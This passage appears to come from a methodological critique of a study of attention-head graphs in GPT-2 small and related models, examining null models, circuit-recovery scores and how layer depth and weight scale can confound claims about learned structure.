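Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The edge's weight is the sum of the three strengths and measures how well A's output could reach B, whether or not the model uses that route.

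For the activity graph, Li and colleagues recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token and correlated these lengths between heads. In a second version, they first removed the part of each length that could be predicted from the length of the residual stream, because all heads in a layer share that input. They then set negative correlations to zero and divided the heads into communities.

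The study describes four nulls, with 10,000 draws each:

- Phase randomisation scrambles the timing of each head's activity. It keeps the head's own rhythm but breaks its links with other heads.
- Edge swaps keep each head's degree in the activity graph, with no stated restriction by layer.
- Index permutation shuffles the numbers of the heads within each layer and recalculates the weight-based edges.
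- Label permutation keeps the communities and shuffles the roles that earlier research had assigned to the heads.

Index permutation only renames the nodes. In the eight-node example, exchanging d and e changes a→d 0.9 into a→e 0.9 and a→e 0.4 into a→d 0.4, and does the same for every other edge at d or e. The graph still has two triangles, the same degrees and the same weights. Clustering, modularity, path lengths and rich clubs do not depend on node names, so every draw gives the observed value. The p-value is therefore 1 and the z-score is undefined, whatever the model has learned.

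Permutation works for statistics that depend on names or groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tested whether heads that share key and value weights also receive similar edges through their queries, which they don't share. The similarity was 0.981 within these groups and 0.958 between them. Shuffling the group labels gave an average difference of zero with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

This report proposes a small change that would make index permutation a test of the graph itself. In each layer, the program could shuffle the heads' write matrices separately from their read matrices. A head would then receive edges like one original head and send edges like another. Every layer pair would keep its set of edge weights, but the number of strong paths and triangles through a layer could change.

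### Recovering a known circuit

Li and colleagues tested their communities on a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something in a sentence with two names. Earlier research had sorted these heads into seven roles. If the communities reflect function, heads with the same role should tend to share a community.

The main measure was normalised mutual information (NMI). If C is a head's community, Y its role, I their mutual information and H entropy,

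NMI = 2 I(C; Y) / (H(C) + H(Y)).

The score is 0 if communities carry no information about roles and 1 if the two match exactly. The study also reports purity, the share of heads that belong to the most common community for their role. The last row of the table was calculated for this report from the published positions of the 26 heads.

| Grouping | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, plain correlation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
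| Trained model, shared input removed | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Random-weight model | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, roles shuffled | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Layers 0–5 in one group, layers 6–11 in the other | 0.43 | 0.96 |

The trained model's NMI is 0.41 / 0.05 = 8.2 times that of the random-weight model, or 7.4 times with the shared input removed. It is only 0.41 / 0.17 = 2.4 times the NMI for shuffled roles, or 2.2 times with the shared input removed. Changing the baseline alone shrinks the effect from about eightfold to about twofold, though it remains significant, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.002.

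Shuffling the role labels gives a better estimate of chance here than a random-weight model does, because it keeps the number and size of the communities fixed. With only 26 heads and seven roles, any division into several communities will match the roles to some extent, and how much depends on that number and size. The random model's score of 0.05 therefore needs its own permutation baseline, which the study doesn't report.

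Purity shows how much this matters, because it ranks the two baselines in the opposite order. The random-weight model scores 0.70, slightly above the 0.66 for shuffled roles. If all 26 heads were in one community, purity would be 1 and NMI would be 0. The random-weight model may be closer to that extreme, with most of the circuit's heads in one large community.

Neither baseline accounts for depth. The heads that detect repeated names or attend to the previous token are in layers 0 to 4. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are in layers 5 and 6, and the heads that suppress the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8. Layers 9 to 11 contain the three kinds of head that directly raise or lower the probability of a name. Cutting the model in half between layers 5 and 6 gives higher NMI and purity than the communities do. Since heads in the same layer tend to be active together, the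 communities may have recovered little more than depth.

A fairer null would shuffle roles only among heads in the same layer. Every layer up to layer 8 contains heads with at most one role, so only the 13 heads in layers 9 to 11 could swap roles. There are 6 × 30 × 3 = 540 possible arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/540, or about 0.002. This would test whether the communities separate the three late roles from one another. The layer already determines the other four roles, so for those roles we can't separate function from depth in this circuit.

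### What the random weights changed

Li and colleagues also compared whole graphs and found a modularity of 0.176 in the trained model's activity graph and 0.008 in the random model's. They conclude that the structure comes from the learned weights and not from the architecture alone. This difference supports their conclusion, but the learned structure could still be mostly a division by depth. Heads in a random model also share their layer's input but barely form communities, so this baseline doesn't reproduce the layer pattern that a null for the trained graph should keep.

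Li and colleagues found that the largest weight-based edge was about 100,000 times as strong in the trained model as in one with fresh initial weights. Each edge strength comes from a product of four weight matrices, so if the weights in all four are 18 times as large, the product is 18⁴, or about 105,000, times as large. Some of the difference may therefore come from the size of the weights rather than their arrangement. Redrawing the random weights to match the size of those in each trained matrix would test this.

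A second trained model can also serve as a baseline. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads. In GPT-2, the correlation between weight-based and activity-based edges was 0.20 in both the middle and late layers. In Pythia, it was 0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late ones. Their shared layer and head counts alone can't explain this contrast, which could come from differences in training data, optimiser or the way the models represent position.

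### Equal density, different graphs

To compare thresholded graphs, researchers often keep the same share of the strongest edges in both models. This equalises total density but not the density of each layer pair.

GPT-2 small has 66 layer pairs with 144 possible edges each, or 9,504 in all. In an untrained model where all layers have weights of the same size, the edges are almost equally strong. Under the formula that Li and colleagues use, their strengths should differ by only about 1%. If we keep the strongest 950 edges, about 10%, we are therefore picking nearly at random, so every layer pair has a density close to 10% and most heads have a degree near 13.

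Training can spread the same 950 edges very differently. Suppose 600 of them join neighbouring layers and 350 join layers further apart.

| Layer pairs | Possible edges | Density, untrained | Density, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring (11 pairs) | 1,584 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Further apart (55 pairs) | 7,920 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If the edges are otherwise random, the expected number of triangles is about 380 in the untrained graph and 243 in the trained one. The trained graph has fewer triangles because fewer of its edges skip layers. The layer-pair densities therefore explain the whole drop of about a third, but a researcher who compared only these two graphs might try to explain it by how the heads work together.

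The trained and random graphs can also differ in their degrees. Li and colleagues describe hub heads in the trained graph and nearly uniform edges in the random one. A rich club among the trained model's hubs has no clear counterpart in a graph where every head has about the same degree.

Setting a separate threshold for each layer pair would equalise the layer-pair densities but not the degrees. It would also force the trained graph to include weak edges between layers that hardly interact.

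### Crossing the two baselines

A two-way design uses both kinds of null. Researchers build one graph from the trained model and one from an untrained model, then rewire each with swaps inside every layer pair. They take the same measurement on all four kinds of graph. Continuing the example, suppose the trained graph has 300 triangles instead of the 243 expected from its densities, and the rewired graphs have the expected numbers.

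| Weights | Original graph | Rewired graphs (mean) | Original minus rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 300 | 243 | +57 |
| Untrained | 380 | 380 | 0 |
| Trained minus untrained | −80 | −137 | +57 |

The usual comparison with a random-weight model gives only the net change, −80 triangles. The design splits this into two effects of training. Changes to the layer-pair densities and degrees removed 137 triangles, and the arrangement of the remaining edges added 57.

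In general, if T and U are the values for the trained and untrained graphs, and T_r and U_r are the means after rewiring,

T − U = (T_r − U_r) + [(T − T_r) − (U − U_r)].

The term in square brackets is the wiring effect that training adds beyond per-pair degrees. The untrained row matters because U − U_r may not be zero. In an activity graph, for example, shared input and the triangles that correlations create can produce clustering without any training. Comparing the trained graph only with its rewired version would lead us to attribute that clustering to learning. For the small-world study of attention heads, the untrained row would show how much of the index appears in an untrained model.

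One untrained model is a single random draw, no matter how many times researchers rewire its graph, so reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 untrained models. This is feasible for small models. Li and colleagues' whole analysis of GPT-2 small takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so 19 runs would take less than ten hours.

The simplest approach is to report results for both untrained models, one with initial weights and one with redrawn weights, in separate rows. If the rows agree, the size of the weights makes little difference to the result; otherwise, part of the apparent effect of training comes from larger weights in some layers. For unthresholded graphs, researchers can anneal the weights within each layer pair instead of swapping edges.
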